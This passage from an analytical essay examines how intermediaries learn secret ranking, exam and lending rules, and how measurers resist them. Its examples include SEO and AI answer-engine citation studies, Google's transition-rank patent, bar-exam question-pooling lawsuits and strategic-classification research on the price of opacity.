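King also found things that he and others had misjudged. The industry had long argued about how Panda, a major change to Google's ranking, worked and whether it used machine learning. King concluded from a Google patent that it was far simpler than people thought. In one version, Google adjusts a site's scores by

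M = IL/RQ,

where IL is the number of independent links to the site and RQ is the number of searches that refer to it. That is not conclusive either, since a company doesn't have to use what it patents. King had also once doubted that authorship could be a workable signal across the whole web. The documentation shows that Google stores authors' names and tries to tell whether a person named on a page wrote it, though not whether this affects the page's rank.

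A list of features is not a list of weights. Nayak said that Google uses more than 100 raw signals and adds up their logarithms to form broader ones. In simplified form, a score is

S = w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂ + …,

where each x is a raw signal and each w is its weight. Suppose links have a weight of 0.5 and some other signal has a weight of 0.05. If a competitor has twice as many links, a page would need 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much of the other signal to make up for it. Yet both signals would look equally important in the leaked list.

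King found no scoring formulas in the documents, so he could not settle whether some people were right that links had become less important. Nayak's call confirms only that PageRank, Google's original measure based on links, still contributes to its quality signals. Fishkin warned that Google does not necessarily use every feature listed.

A competitor might be able to imitate the ranking without knowing any weights. Nayak said that a few hundred combinations of searches and results would be enough to approximate certain signals and begin to recreate Google's search. He had a reason to make copying sound easy, since Google was opposing proposals that it share data with competitors. An imitation would be of limited use to an SEO client. It might correctly predict that a famous site will rank first, but a small shop cannot become famous by editing a page.

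### What consultants share, and where they draw the line

SEO consultants publish much of what they learn. King released his analysis for free and told readers to hire his agency if they wanted advice on applying it. Fishkin hosted a weekly video series for a decade while Moz grew to more than 35,000 paying customers. A published discovery advertises the consultant, and each client still needs help applying it. This approach would work less well for a tax threshold, because a client who has read the number may need no further advice.

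*Rethinking Gaming* (Kozlowska, 2021) summarizes Malte Ziewitz's fieldwork on how search-optimization consultants in the UK decide what is acceptable. Search companies distinguish good optimization from bad, but the boundary keeps shifting, and Ziewitz found that consultants have to work out how to stay on the right side of it. He calls this their "ethical work". According to the Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Shady Cultures*, search companies usually tolerate optimization but will penalize a site or drop it from their index if they think it has gone too far.

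Consultants therefore face a second hidden criterion, which is what the search company will punish. Testing it is much riskier than testing the ranking, because a failed test could remove a client's site from the results. This gives firms a reason to learn from other people's penalties instead of incurring their own.

Two of Nayak's examples are clear cases, one of improving pages and one of gaming the ranking. When Google announced that it would favour pages that worked well on phones, site owners could raise their rankings by making their pages easier to use. Advertisers exploited a signal based on links by building "content farms", large sites full of useless pages that existed to attract searchers and show them ads, and Google's engineers had to develop new signals in response. Much ordinary SEO is harder to classify. A clearer title may help people find what they need, or it may only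 draw clicks away from an equally good page.

### AI answer engines

Firms now sell similar advice about ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and other answer engines, under the name generative engine optimization. They commonly recommend adding a list of frequently asked questions, a summary box, an author's name, or markup that labels a page's contents for machines.

Answer engines give noisier feedback than a ranked list. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked two versions of ChatGPT the same 80 questions, 20 times each. Of the pages ChatGPT considered for a question, 41 percent appeared in only one of the 20 runs with the older version, and 45 percent with the newer one.

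This noise makes experiments slow. Suppose a rewrite raises the chance that an answer cites a page from 20 to 25 percent. The formula used earlier for audit rates shows that a reliable test needs about 1,090 answers for each version of the page. A site owner who asks one question a day would need three years per version, while a firm that asks 100 different questions a day would need 11 days.

The largest recent academic study shows how badly simple correlations can mislead such firms. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity every day for 90 days. They used 651 questions about home internet in the United States and 55 about business software, which produced 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations. They first compared pages across all websites, as a simple correlation study would, and then compared each page only with others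 on the same site. These are their results for home internet:

| Feature | Difference in citations across websites | Difference within the same website |
|---|---|---|
| FAQ list | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Machine-readable markup | +7.5% | −5.3% |
| Faster page (by one standard deviation) | +11.7% | −1.1% |

All the differences across websites are statistically significant, but none of the differences within a website are. Popular sites simply use these features more. FAQ lists appeared on 43 percent of pages in the most-cited quarter of websites, but on only 23 percent in the least-cited quarter. If the two groups had the same number of pages, and pages in the first got twice as many citations, pages with an FAQ list would average 16 percent more citations than pages without one, even if the lists had no effect.

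The optimization company Discovered Labs found the same pattern when it pooled about two million citations from questions written for 19 of its clients (Moore and Dunne, 2026, *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*). The apparent benefits of the usual checklist mostly shrank or reversed when it compared pages within the same site. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, but this finding undercuts advice that firms like it sell.

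The advice to match a page closely to users' questions did hold up. Chen and Koudas found that pages whose best-matching paragraph was one standard deviation closer to the questions got 15.5 percent more citations than other pages on the same site. Closer titles were associated with 14.1 percent more citations. These are correlations, and such pages may also differ in other ways that affect citations.

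To see why most page features mattered so little, Chen and Koudas sent the home-internet questions to ChatGPT's model again and recorded its searches. The model turned each question into about four searches, looked at 26 pages on average and cited three. It cited only pages that its searches had returned. It cited 44 percent of the pages at the top of its list, but only 3.5 percent of those between places 11 and 20. How often a page appeared in these searches, and how high, explained 32 percent of the variation in ChatGPT's citations within websites, while the page features together explained 2.8 percent.

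The hidden criterion is hard to pin down because ChatGPT writes new searches each time it is asked a question. The searches from two runs of the same question on the same day overlapped by only 2.7 percent. Google's rankings were little help in predicting which pages ChatGPT would retrieve, since 97 percent of those pages were missing from Google's first 50 results for the same searches.

Chen and Koudas accessed small models through OpenAI's API, and the public ChatGPT website may behave differently. When Jiang and colleagues tried to predict which pages the website would cite, the API and Google's results together identified only 26 to 28 percent of them. The website's search behavior also changes between versions. ChatGPT 5.2 ran several searches for every recorded answer, while version 5.3 did so for only 6 percent.

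Controlled experiments can separate the effect of a page's presentation from the effect of the search that finds it. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, recorded an AI agent's searches for everyday questions and picked 113 pairs of pages that supported the same fact. They rewrote one page of each pair both as continuous prose and as structured text with headings and lists, then had the model answer again with everything else unchanged. The structured version got 0.50 more citations per answer (95 percent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.84). But the model was only 4.5 percentage points more likely to cite the page at all, a difference that could be due to chance. Structure may therefore help pages the model already uses more than it helps pages the model ignores.

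Selvam and Ghosh also tested the effect of a page's position in the search results. In the original answers, the model cited 85 percent of pages in first place and 43 percent of those in fifth. When they swapped the two pages of a pair and changed nothing else, moving up raised a page's chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage points in the main test and not at all in a second one. Most of the original gap probably arose because better pages came first. Chen and Koudas found a larger effect when they showed ChatGPT's model the same eight sources in different orders. It cited a source in 60 percent of answers when the source came first and 43 percent when it came last. Order had no such effect on Gemini's model.

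A model's existing associations with a brand can affect its rankings, and editing a page cannot fully control them. Chen and Koudas gave models product descriptions with and without brand names. With the names shown, ChatGPT's model ranked the internet provider Spectrum in its top three less often, by 33 percentage points, and Google Fiber more often, by 12 points, although the facts were the same.

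Even good ranking advice loses value as a firm sells it to more rival clients. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested ways of rewriting pages on more than 1,900 questions and searches. Only three of 54 combinations of method and subject significantly improved a page's place among the citations. The best method for shop products, adding a summary for the model at the top of the page, moved the page up by 0.36 places on average. As more competing pages used the same method, the average gain fell steadily towards zero, because one page can rise only if another falls. An optimization firm that gives ten rival shops the same advice therefore leaves them roughly where they started, whereas an accountant can give every client the same warning about travel expenses without making it less useful to any of them.

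## How measurers slow the leak

A measurer can lengthen the time T = m/(N·r) that an intermediary needs to learn a rule by giving each client less feedback (lower r), making the rule take more observations to learn (higher m), or stopping clients from pooling what they know (lower N). It can also change the rule before T has passed.

### Less feedback, or later feedback

Suppose a lender's score adds up ten weighted features and a constant. If the lender tells applicants their exact scores, an adviser can solve for the eleven unknowns using eleven applicants whose features differ enough. If the lender only accepts or refuses, the adviser needs on the order of 11/0.05 = 220 applicants to get the error down to 5 percent, according to the learning-theory formula for yes-or-no verdicts. Withholding the score makes each applicant about a twentieth as useful to the adviser, which has the same effect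 as dividing r by 20.

Honest applicants lose the same information. Someone who missed the cutoff by one point gets the same letter as someone who missed it by 250, and can't tell whether to try again next month or spend years paying off debts. Appeals also become harder, because an applicant who doesn't know a particular debt counted against them has no reason to check whether the lender has confused them with somebody else.

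Examiners gain little from withholding scores if they reuse their questions, because candidates can remember a question without knowing how they did on it.

Delay mainly slows people who probe one step at a time. An adviser who relies on clients' ordinary verdicts waits out the delay only once, and after that the verdicts arrive as often as before. But the seven-step search for an income limit described earlier takes seven weeks if each verdict takes a week, and 16 months if each takes 70 days. An adviser with 99 clients who can test all the incomes in one round would wait only 70 days.

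Google's guidance on spam updates describes a delay of this kind. After a site fixes a spam policy violation, it may recover only as Google's automated systems learn "over a period of months" that it has changed. The wait can be as long for an owner who broke a rule by mistake as for a spammer.

Google also limits what it tells outsiders about ranking in general. It traces this caution to its 1999 paper on PageRank, after which spammers began paying each other for links. Google is now resisting a court order to disclose search data. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) reports that Google's head of search, Elizabeth Reid, argued in an affidavit that complying would do the company immediate and irreparable harm.

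### Why noise favours large intermediaries

A measurer can raise m, the number of observations an adviser needs, by adding random errors to its verdicts, but it takes many errors to raise m substantially. Suppose a fixed share β of yes-or-no verdicts is wrong at random. If an adviser only wants to predict the verdicts, errors included, m is multiplied by the factor of 1/(1 − 2β) given earlier. Recovering the rule behind the verdicts with the same precision multiplies m by about 1/(1 − 2β)². Even with this larger factor, a lender would have to get about 15 percent of its decisions wrong to double m.

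Numerical scores show who benefits. Suppose a certain feature secretly adds 2 points to a credit score, half of an adviser's clients have the feature, and each client gets one score a year. The lender adds a random error with standard deviation σ to every score. If the adviser can adjust for the other differences between clients, an 80 percent chance of detecting the 2 points requires

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/2²

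clients in each group. The table shows how long this takes for advisers of different sizes. The last column shows the cost in accuracy, which is how often an applicant who deserves 20 points more than another would get the lower score.

| Random error (σ) | Scores needed | 31 clients | 1,000 clients | 100,000 clients | Better applicant scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 196 | 6 years | 10 weeks | 17 hours | 0.2% |
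| 10 points | 784 | 25 years | 9 months | 3 days | 8% |
| 20 points | 3,136 | 101 years | 3 years | 11 days | 24% |

Raising the error from 5 to 20 points delays the smallest adviser by 95 years and the largest by about ten days. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of scores, so a large pool can remove most of it. An applicant has only one score and can't reduce the error this way. Noise can help the largest adviser's business, since its smaller rivals can no longer work out the rule.

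Errors that clients share behave differently. If the lender adds 5 points to everyone's score for a season, the adviser cancels them out by comparing clients. The lender could also randomly change the feature's weight for a season, for example from 2 points to −1, which changes the rule instead of adding noise to the scores. A large adviser will learn the new weight quickly, but it can't predict next season's, however many clients it has.

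### Google's patent on misleading ranks

A measurer can also send false signals to people who experiment on it. Google first applied for a patent on this idea in June 2005. In an ordinary ranking system, a page's score changes in a single step when its links or text change, so a spammer learns the effect as soon as the new score applies. The system Google describes puts a "transition rank" between the old score and the new one.

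In one version, the score moves like a weight on a spring with a damper. A standard equation for such a system is

P″ = k₁(R − P) − k₂P′,

where R is the score the page has now earned, P is the score the search engine actually uses, P′ is the speed at which P is changing, and P″ is its acceleration. The constants k₁ and k₂ set how fast P moves and how strongly the damper slows it. In the patent's example, P takes about 70 days to reach R. In another version, the score first moves the wrong way, falling for about 20 days before it rises to its new level, again after about 70 days. The patent also allows for simple delays and random responses.

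In the patent's example, a page has a score of 0.6, where higher is better, and its owner uses spam techniques that should raise the score by 10 percent to 0.66. Suppose the owner's consultant buys links to the page and the score drops to 0.57 in the first two weeks. The consultant will probably conclude that the links did harm, and the client, according to the patent, will be upset. If the consultant removes the links, the score returns to 0.6 and nobody finds out that they would have worked. If the score instead rises very slowly, the consultant may decide that there were too few links and add more.

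These reactions also help Google identify spammers. An owner who keeps undoing changes when the page's rank drops, or making more when the rank is slow to respond, is probably watching the ranking and trying to control it. *Ranking documents*, an earlier patent in the same family, covers observing such changes during the transition. If the changes suggest spam but don't settle the question, the search engine can make the page's rank swing more widely or add random noise to it to provoke a clearer reaction. Once it has identified a page as spam, it can investigate the page, ignore it or lower its rank.

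The search engine can choose a response for each page, or one for a whole site, a server, or a group of pages with the same author or layout. If a firm runs a split test on 100 pages of a site and they respond in different random ways, some of the noise averages out. If they all move the wrong way together, testing more pages doesn't help, and the firm has to compare several sites, which an optimization firm with many clients can do but a single shop can't.

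A firm can also make a change, leave it in place for three months and measure the result once the score has settled. If each test has to last at least 70 days, the firm can run only about five rounds a year instead of twelve monthly ones. It can still run many tests at once in each round, so the patent would slow a large firm's experiments without preventing them.

Google obtained two related patents, which Search Engine Journal dates to 2012 and 2014, but nobody outside the company has shown that it uses this system. The closest public evidence is an interview with Matt Cutts, then Google's head of search spam, transcribed in Schwartz's *Google's Matt Cutts On Search Spammers* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2013). Cutts said that many Google algorithms were "specifically designed to frustrate spammers", and that some gave a site's owner a hint of a drop a week or two before it happened. This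 shows that Google manipulated the timing of feedback on purpose, but the hints came before real drops, whereas the patent describes a false one.

Outsiders also can't settle the question by watching ranks. Search Engine Journal reports that Google's John Mueller confirmed in 2018 that new pages move up and down in the results before stabilizing. Google could be misleading the pages' owners, giving new pages a temporary score, or testing how many people click on them.

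Site owners discussing the patent on the forum WebmasterWorld (2012) guessed that Google would apply it only to sites it already suspected. One worried that innocent sites would be harmed, because a page can move up only if others move down. Searchers would be worse off too, because a page that deserves its higher score would appear in the wrong place for up to 70 days.

### Lawsuits over pooled exam questions

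Some examiners have sued intermediaries to stop the pooling altogether. ETS's suit against Kaplan ended in a settlement, but two later disputes produced much fuller court records.

The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes the Multistate Bar Examination, a 200-question test that most US states use to license lawyers. About 60 questions in each test are reused from earlier tests so that the NCBE can compare their difficulty. In *National Conference of Bar Examiners v. Multistate Legal Studies* (2006), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found that employees of PMBR, a test-preparation company, collected questions by sitting nearly every exam and taking notes afterwards. Robert Feinberg, one of PMBR's founders, had taken the exam more than 20 times. Between 2001 and 2003, PMBR staff took the Alaska bar exam eight times and failed seven times. They chose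 Alaska because only Alaska allowed scratch paper.

In 2004 PMBR taught more than 40,000 students, nearly 60 percent of everyone who took the test. A few people's notes could therefore reach most of the country's candidates. If candidates did well on the repeated questions because they had practised them, the NCBE might wrongly conclude that they were a stronger group than earlier ones, which would distort its comparisons between tests.

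In February 2003 a supervisor in Anchorage stopped Feinberg as he left the room with a page of notes. The NCBE then compared every practice question in PMBR's simulated exam since 2001 with its own database, and challenged 113 of them. The judge, John Fullam, found that PMBR had copied nearly all 113. One practice question turned "X10 widgets" into "X-10 gidgets". PMBR claimed to have written its questions independently, but after it agreed to stay away from the real exam during the case, it wrote no new questions for the simulated exam for 18 months.

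To attract customers, PMBR had run advertisements quoting students who had recognized questions on the real test. This made the copying easier to suspect, but an outside review for the NCBE in 2001 had found nothing suspicious. The NCBE's earlier lawsuits, in 1978 and 1990, had not stopped the company.

Fullam ordered PMBR and its founders to pay $11,961,787. Only $59,000 of this was for a direct expense, reprinting a compromised exam. The rest was a third of PMBR's revenue from its three-day course since July 2001. He also barred PMBR's employees from taking the exam unless they were seeking to qualify as lawyers in the jurisdiction where they took it.

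The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies doctors, faced a company that relied more on its customers' memories. Arora Board Review charged doctors $1,000 to $1,495 for a course, according to ABIM (2010), and encouraged them to send in questions they remembered from their exams. Hayden (2024), in *American Board of Internal Medicine v. Jamie Salas Rushford*, traces ABIM's suspicions to sample questions on the company's website.

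ABIM then investigated in person. According to Courthouse News, it alleged that an employee attended a six-day course in May 2009 where about 350 doctors received hundreds of questions much like ABIM's own. Investigators later watched an assistant to Rajender Arora, the company's owner, take unscheduled breaks from an exam to write notes in her car. ABIM accused Arora of collecting about 1,000 questions in all.

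US marshals seized materials from Arora's home in December 2009. According to ABIM, he agreed in a settlement six months later to pay damages and never again offer a live test-preparation course. The day before the settlement, ABIM had sanctioned 139 doctors for sharing or seeking questions, suspending those already certified for up to five years. It also removed hundreds of questions from its pool. Arora's records had helped ABIM find doctors it could not have identified from their exam results alone. When an intermediary pools many people's knowledge, the measurer can look for their names in one place.

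Punishing individual doctors was expensive for the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM). Sarah Von Muller had paid Arora $480 and promised to report questions from her gastroenterology exam. According to *ABIM v. Von Muller* (Joyner, 2012), she later recalled between 50 and 75 of them, and ABIM withdrew 77. A jury awarded ABIM $91,114. In a later ruling, Joyner (2014) put ABIM's legal fees on the copyright claim alone at more than $859,000, of which Von Muller had to repay $41,223. ABIM had spent over $1 million more defending itself against her counterclaims. It had sued four other doctors at the same time, and those cases ended over questions of jurisdiction.

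In January 2026 ABIM lost an appeal against Jaime Salas Rushford, a doctor who had emailed notes to Arora in 2009. ABIM's claim had come down to 46 questions (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026, *American Board of Internal Medicine v. Jaime Salas Rushford*). ABIM believed his notes came from a colleague who had just taken the exam, but it did not produce a copy of her exam or show how likely it was to contain those questions. The court therefore found too little evidence that he had copied the questions. One of the three judges added that copyright protects the questions but not the medical concepts they test, and that notes in another form were not similar enough.

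Copyright offers limited protection against pooling. It can stop a company from selling a copied exam question, but not from telling students which topics come up most often. It helps a lender or tax authority even less, because an adviser who infers a rule from refusals or audits hasn't copied any text.

Examiners can rely on contracts instead, such as the pledge ABIM makes doctors sign before the exam. Part of the award against Von Muller was for breaking that pledge. But ABIM also tells doctors not to discuss any exam content. Taken literally, this stops a doctor from asking a colleague whether a question was medically wrong, so honest candidates lose a way to find mistakes worth appealing. A tax authority would have even more trouble with such a ban, since taxpayers need to discuss their audits with their accountants.

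### Licensing intermediaries and making them liable

A measurer can also offer intermediaries a legal way to do business. The NCBE licenses about 1,100 retired questions for a fee, but PMBR dismissed them in a brochure ("who needs 'em?") because they would never appear again. Retired questions help students practise, but they are much less useful than a preview of the next exam.

In August 2024, the State Bar of California hired Kaplan to write bar exam questions to replace the NCBE's. Above the Law's *Kaplan Steps In To Dig California Bar Out Of Bankruptcy Hole* (2024) reports that the five-year contract was worth $8.25 million. Kaplan agreed to stop selling California-specific bar courses and to write study guides that the State Bar would give away. This removed Kaplan's reason to exploit the exam, although other companies could still collect its questions.

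California had little time to test the arrangement. After a troubled exam in February 2025, the state's supreme court ordered a return to the NCBE's test, according to ABA Journal's *California State Bar settles suit with vendor over troubled exam*. The State Bar sued the company that delivered the exam, so the episode is not good evidence against hiring an intermediary to write one.

Making advisers liable for their clients' gaming reduces what they gain from a secret. Suppose a tax preparer can charge $20 for advice on staying below an audit threshold, and the authority audits 2 percent of returns. If the preparer must pay a $1,000 penalty for every audited return that uses the advice, the expected penalty is also $20, and the advice is no longer worth selling. If each return carries a code identifying its preparer, as in Italy, the authority can also pool evidence by checking the returns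 of that preparer's other clients for the same trick.

This may leave honest clients with worse advice, because a preparer who fears a penalty may refuse to support a legitimate but unusual deduction. Licensing can also reduce the number of advisers and push clients towards the largest firms, which learn fastest. Licensing does not cover anonymous forums, which have no licence to revoke.

### Replacing the criterion in time

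If a measurer can't keep a rule from leaking, it can replace the rule before the leak becomes useful. Suppose a rule takes 2,700 observations to learn, and the largest intermediary sees 900 a month. The measurer then has three months to change the rule. If the intermediary triples its clients, it sees 2,700 observations a month, and the measurer has only one month. The deadline depends on the largest pool, however slowly everyone else learns. The measurer can extend the deadline by giving less informative feedback. If this halves the original number of useful observations to 450 a month, the measurer has six months instead of three.

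Three months is the latest safe date for changing the rule, but gaming may start earlier because a client might gain from a guess that is probably right long before the adviser is confident. The new rule also has to differ enough from the old one. If it keeps eight of ten weights and the adviser knows which two changed, the adviser has much less to learn. If this cuts the observations needed to a fifth, or 540, the adviser will catch up in about 18 days.

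Search engines can replace their rules quickly. PPC Land's *Google reverses spam report policy* reports that a Google spam update in March 2026 rolled out worldwide in about 19.5 hours, the fastest on record. Google released another in August, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Confirms Search Spam Team Is Fighting & Well Resourced*. A firm that had learned the old spam rules then had to check which of its findings still held.

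Such changes can hurt the businesses being ranked. Google introduced a policy against "site reputation abuse", in which a respected site hosts unrelated material that benefits from its good ranking. The UK's competition regulator noted in January 2026 that some publishers lost significant traffic and revenue afterwards. Google replied that the policy was a response to manipulation. Even if the policy was justified, businesses that rely on a ranking take a risk when they invest in meeting its criteria, because the criteria may soon change.

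Exam questions take longer to replace. A suitable medical question can take several years to develop, and ABIM put the cost of Von Muller's leak at $3,926 per question, including the investigation. At that price, replacing the 1,000 questions Arora allegedly collected would cost about $3.9 million. An examiner that replaced every question at once would also lose the repeated questions it uses to compare different groups of candidates.

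A tax authority also needs data to build a good rule. The IRS built its DIF formula from random audits that it carried out only every three years. If it changed the formula every three months, it would make most of the changes without new evidence about which returns deserved an audit.

A measurer in a hurry may therefore have to use a worse proxy. Suppose a lender has four possible rules, with error rates of 10, 11, 13 and 16 percent when nobody games them. Rotating through them every three months gives an average error rate of 12.5 percent. That is better than keeping the best rule if gaming would raise its error rate to 15 percent, but worse if gaming would raise it only to 12 percent.

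Rotation also stops working once the rules repeat. An intermediary that needs three months to learn each rule will know all four by the end of the year. If the lender then returns to the first, the intermediary only has to recognize which of the four is in use. That may take only a few applicants whom the rules would treat differently, rather than another 2,700 observations.

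## When hiding the rule stops paying

A secret rule can harm the measurer even while it stays secret. People who don't know the rule still respond to what they think it is. If the measurer can't foresee their guesses, it may make more mistakes than it would with a published rule.

### How a small error in the guess spreads

Ghalme and colleagues call the difference the price of opacity. In their model, a lender trains a rule f on past cases and makes it strict enough to allow for applicants changing their features to win approval. If the lender publishes f, every applicant who finds approval worth the effort makes the easiest change that secures it. If the lender keeps f secret, each applicant guesses a rule f̂ from m earlier applications and their outcomes, then makes whatever change f̂ seems to require, but the lender still judges the result by f.

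Let err(f, f̂) be the lender's error rate when people respond to the guess, and err(f, f) its error rate when they respond to the real rule. The price of opacity is

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f).

Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose credit score is at least 600 before any gaming, and applicants will raise their scores by up to 20 points to get a loan. The lender therefore sets the cutoff at 620. If it publishes the cutoff, applicants who start between 600 and 619 raise their scores to 620 and get the loan. Those who start below 600 would need more than 20 points, so they don't get one, and the lender makes no mistakes.

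Now suppose the lender keeps the cutoff secret and applicants conclude that it is 619. Those between 600 and 618 raise their scores to 619, those already at 619 do nothing, and the lender wrongly refuses them all. If these applicants make up 15 percent of the total, the lender is wrong about 15 percent of applicants. Before anyone raised their score, the guess and the real rule disagreed only about applicants with exactly 619 points, perhaps one in 130. The error grows because so many people move to the score where the guess is wrong.

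Guessing slightly too high does much less damage. If applicants believe the cutoff is 621, only those at exactly 600 give up, and everyone from 601 upwards gets the loan. An adviser who suspects a cutoff of 619 can therefore help most clients by telling them to aim a little higher.

### When secrecy wins

Secrecy can also make the lender more accurate. In this model, hiding the rule can change a verdict only from approval to refusal, because anyone who can reach approval by guessing could also reach it by knowing the rule. The price of opacity is therefore the share of applicants whom the lender wrongly refuses because of secrecy, minus the share it rightly refuses for the same reason.

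Suppose the lender in the example had set its cutoff too low, at 610. If it publishes the cutoff, everyone who started at 590 or above gets a loan, including the 10 percent of applicants who started between 590 and 599 and don't deserve one. If it keeps the cutoff secret and applicants guess 609, it refuses everyone who started between 590 and 609. That avoids the mistaken loans, but it also turns away the deserving applicants, who started between 600 and 609. If they make up 6 percent of applicants, the price of opacity is 6 − 10 = −4 percentage points.

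This lender could have done even better by publishing a cutoff of 620. But Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy can beat even the best published rule. In one of their simulations, with applicants drawn from two overlapping groups, hiding the rule remained clearly better than publishing it no matter how many verdicts people saw.

They also proved that secrecy must reduce accuracy if it changes the verdict for more than twice as many people as the published rule gets wrong. Anyone whom secrecy rightly keeps out would have been wrongly accepted under the published rule, so these people can't outnumber that rule's errors. More than half of the changes must therefore be for the worse. If the published rule has a 5 percent error rate, for example, secrecy must reduce accuracy once it changes the verdict for more than 10 percent of applicants.

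### The loan experiment

To estimate how much harm hiding a rule might do in practice, Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a US website where people lend to one another. They trained a rule on six features that borrowers can change, such as the amount requested and the number of credit inquiries, and simulated how applicants would respond.

When applicants saw only a few earlier verdicts, the price of opacity was about 9 percentage points. It was still about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096. With 1,024 verdicts, most applicants who changed their features did so in the right direction, but many didn't change them quite enough to be approved.

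Applicants with little information fared worst. When creditworthy applicants had seen very few verdicts, the lender refused roughly half of those it would have approved under a published rule. Prosper once had its own social network, so the researchers could simulate what individuals would learn from their friends and friends of friends. One applicant would have got a loan without changing anything, but the lender had refused all but one of her contacts. She drew the wrong conclusion about the rule, changed her application and was refused. Another could have reached the cutoff with a small change, but had few contacts and wrongly concluded that it would take too large a change.

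The experiment only simulated applicants' responses, and it counted applicants as creditworthy if Prosper had given their requests a good risk grade, which reflects predicted, not actual, repayment. The model also gives each applicant only one attempt. An intermediary whose clients all stopped one point short would notice the refusals and correct its advice for the next group. The price of opacity should therefore be highest when the rule is first hidden and fall as intermediaries learn the rule, although some of that price remained here even after 4,096 verdicts.

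In this model, the lender also doesn't anticipate the applicants' guess. If it could predict how f̂ depends on f, it could train a rule that accounted for the guess. A lender might be able to predict the guess by reading the same advice columns as its applicants, but it would have more trouble if the advice came from a firm that gives it only to paying clients.

### Groups that learn from their own peers

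People from different backgrounds may also learn different parts of a rule. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) studies groups who infer a scoring rule from the features and exact scores of their own peers. The rule is a weighted sum, and a group can learn only about features that vary among its members. Suppose a lender gives income a weight of 3, debts −2 and a past mortgage 4. If nobody in a group has ever had a mortgage, its members can learn the first two weights but not the third. In the model, they cautiously treat the unknown weight as zero, so none of them takes out a mortgage to raise their score.

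Unlike the lender in the previous model, the measurer wants people to improve. It knows what each group can learn and chooses the weights that produce the largest total improvement in true quality. These may differ from the most accurate weights. In one example, three features have a true importance of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. One group can learn about the first and third, the other about the second and third. If the measurer uses the true weights, the two groups improve by 1.11 in total. If it uses equal weights with the same overall size, they improve by 1.15, because more weight falls on the third feature, which both groups can learn about.

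Having different information can by itself make one group improve more than another, but it does not make either group worse off than before. A group can end up worse off only if the groups also differ in how hard particular features are to change, or in how changing one feature affects another. For example, a lender might reward people for closing credit cards because this leads one group to spend less. If members of another group turn to payday lenders instead, their finances get worse even though they followed the rule.

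Bechavod and colleagues tested the model on Taiwanese credit data and US census data, assuming that change was equally hard for everyone. Every group improved, but often by different amounts. In the credit data, the gap in improvement was 0.34 on the model's scale between people aged 25 or under and older people, and 0.05 between two education groups. The researchers assumed that people learn mainly from others of a similar age or education, so these gaps illustrate what could happen.

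An intermediary with clients from every group could close such gaps, because it would see all the features vary. It could also widen them if only one group can afford its advice.

Noisy information about a rule can do more harm to people who can change easily than to people who find it hard. In *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025) find that this can happen when people take a noisy signal of the rule at face value. A likely reason is that people who can change easily make bigger changes in response to a misleading signal. The gap between groups can also grow without limit as the noise increases, but it stays bounded if people weigh the signal against what they already believed.

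### Releasing part of the rule

A measurer can also reveal only part of its rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about which rules are likely. The measurer then announces a set of possible rules that must include the real one. People discard all other rules and make a change if the extra chance of approval is worth the effort or money.

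In the lender example, the true standard is 600 and the cutoff is 610. Applicants value a loan as much as the effort of gaining 20 points, so an extra point is worth the effort only if it raises their chance of approval by at least 5 percentage points. At first they think the cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere between 600 and 625.

| What the lender announces | How applicants respond | Lender's mistakes |
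|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody changes, since each point adds only 4 percentage points | Refuses deserving applicants between 600 and 609 |
| The cutoff is 610 | Everyone above 590 gets to 610 | Approves undeserving applicants between 590 and 599 |
| The cutoff is between 610 and 620 | Everyone above 600 gets to 620 | None |

The third announcement works because each point now adds 10 percentage points to the chance of approval, so anyone who can manage it will go all the way to 620. Only deserving applicants can manage it, but some of them raise their scores more than they need to. An applicant with 612 points would have got the loan anyway but still goes to 620 to be safe.

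The lender in this example could do just as well by raising its cutoff to 620 and publishing it. Partial release is more useful when the measurer can't freely change its rule, perhaps because a regulator has approved it or replacing it would be expensive.

How much to reveal also depends on which mistakes the measurer most wants to avoid. Cohen and colleagues proved that full disclosure best avoids wrongful refusals if people differ on a single score and the cutoff is at least as strict as the true standard. Silence is at least as good as full disclosure for avoiding wrongful approvals, but partial disclosure can sometimes beat both. A scholarship fund that worries about missing deserving students therefore has more reason to publish its cutoff than a lender that worries about bad loans.

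*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) assumes more cautious people, who make a change only if it guarantees approval under every rule the measurer might be using. In one example, an employer says that a coding interview will cover either problem-solving or algorithms, but not both. A candidate who is good at only one has to study the other to be sure of passing, while a candidate who is good at both is ready for either.

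In one simulation, the best fully disclosed rule was right 88.4 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.5 percent when the measurer announced two possible rules and to 99.2 percent with three. In tests on US employment data with simulated responses, accuracy was usually highest at a middle level of disclosure. Hikri and Rosenfeld also let a regulator limit how vague the measurer may be, since people bear the burden of preparing for rules that it never uses.

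Both models assume that people know only what the measurer has announced. A well-chosen range therefore works only until an intermediary pools enough verdicts to narrow it. If the lender announces a range of 610 to 620 and an adviser sees it approve several clients with 610 or 611 points, the adviser can tell a client with 595 points that 610 is enough. The lender then makes the same mistakes as if it had published the exact cutoff, at least among the adviser's clients.

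### Hiding only the current rule

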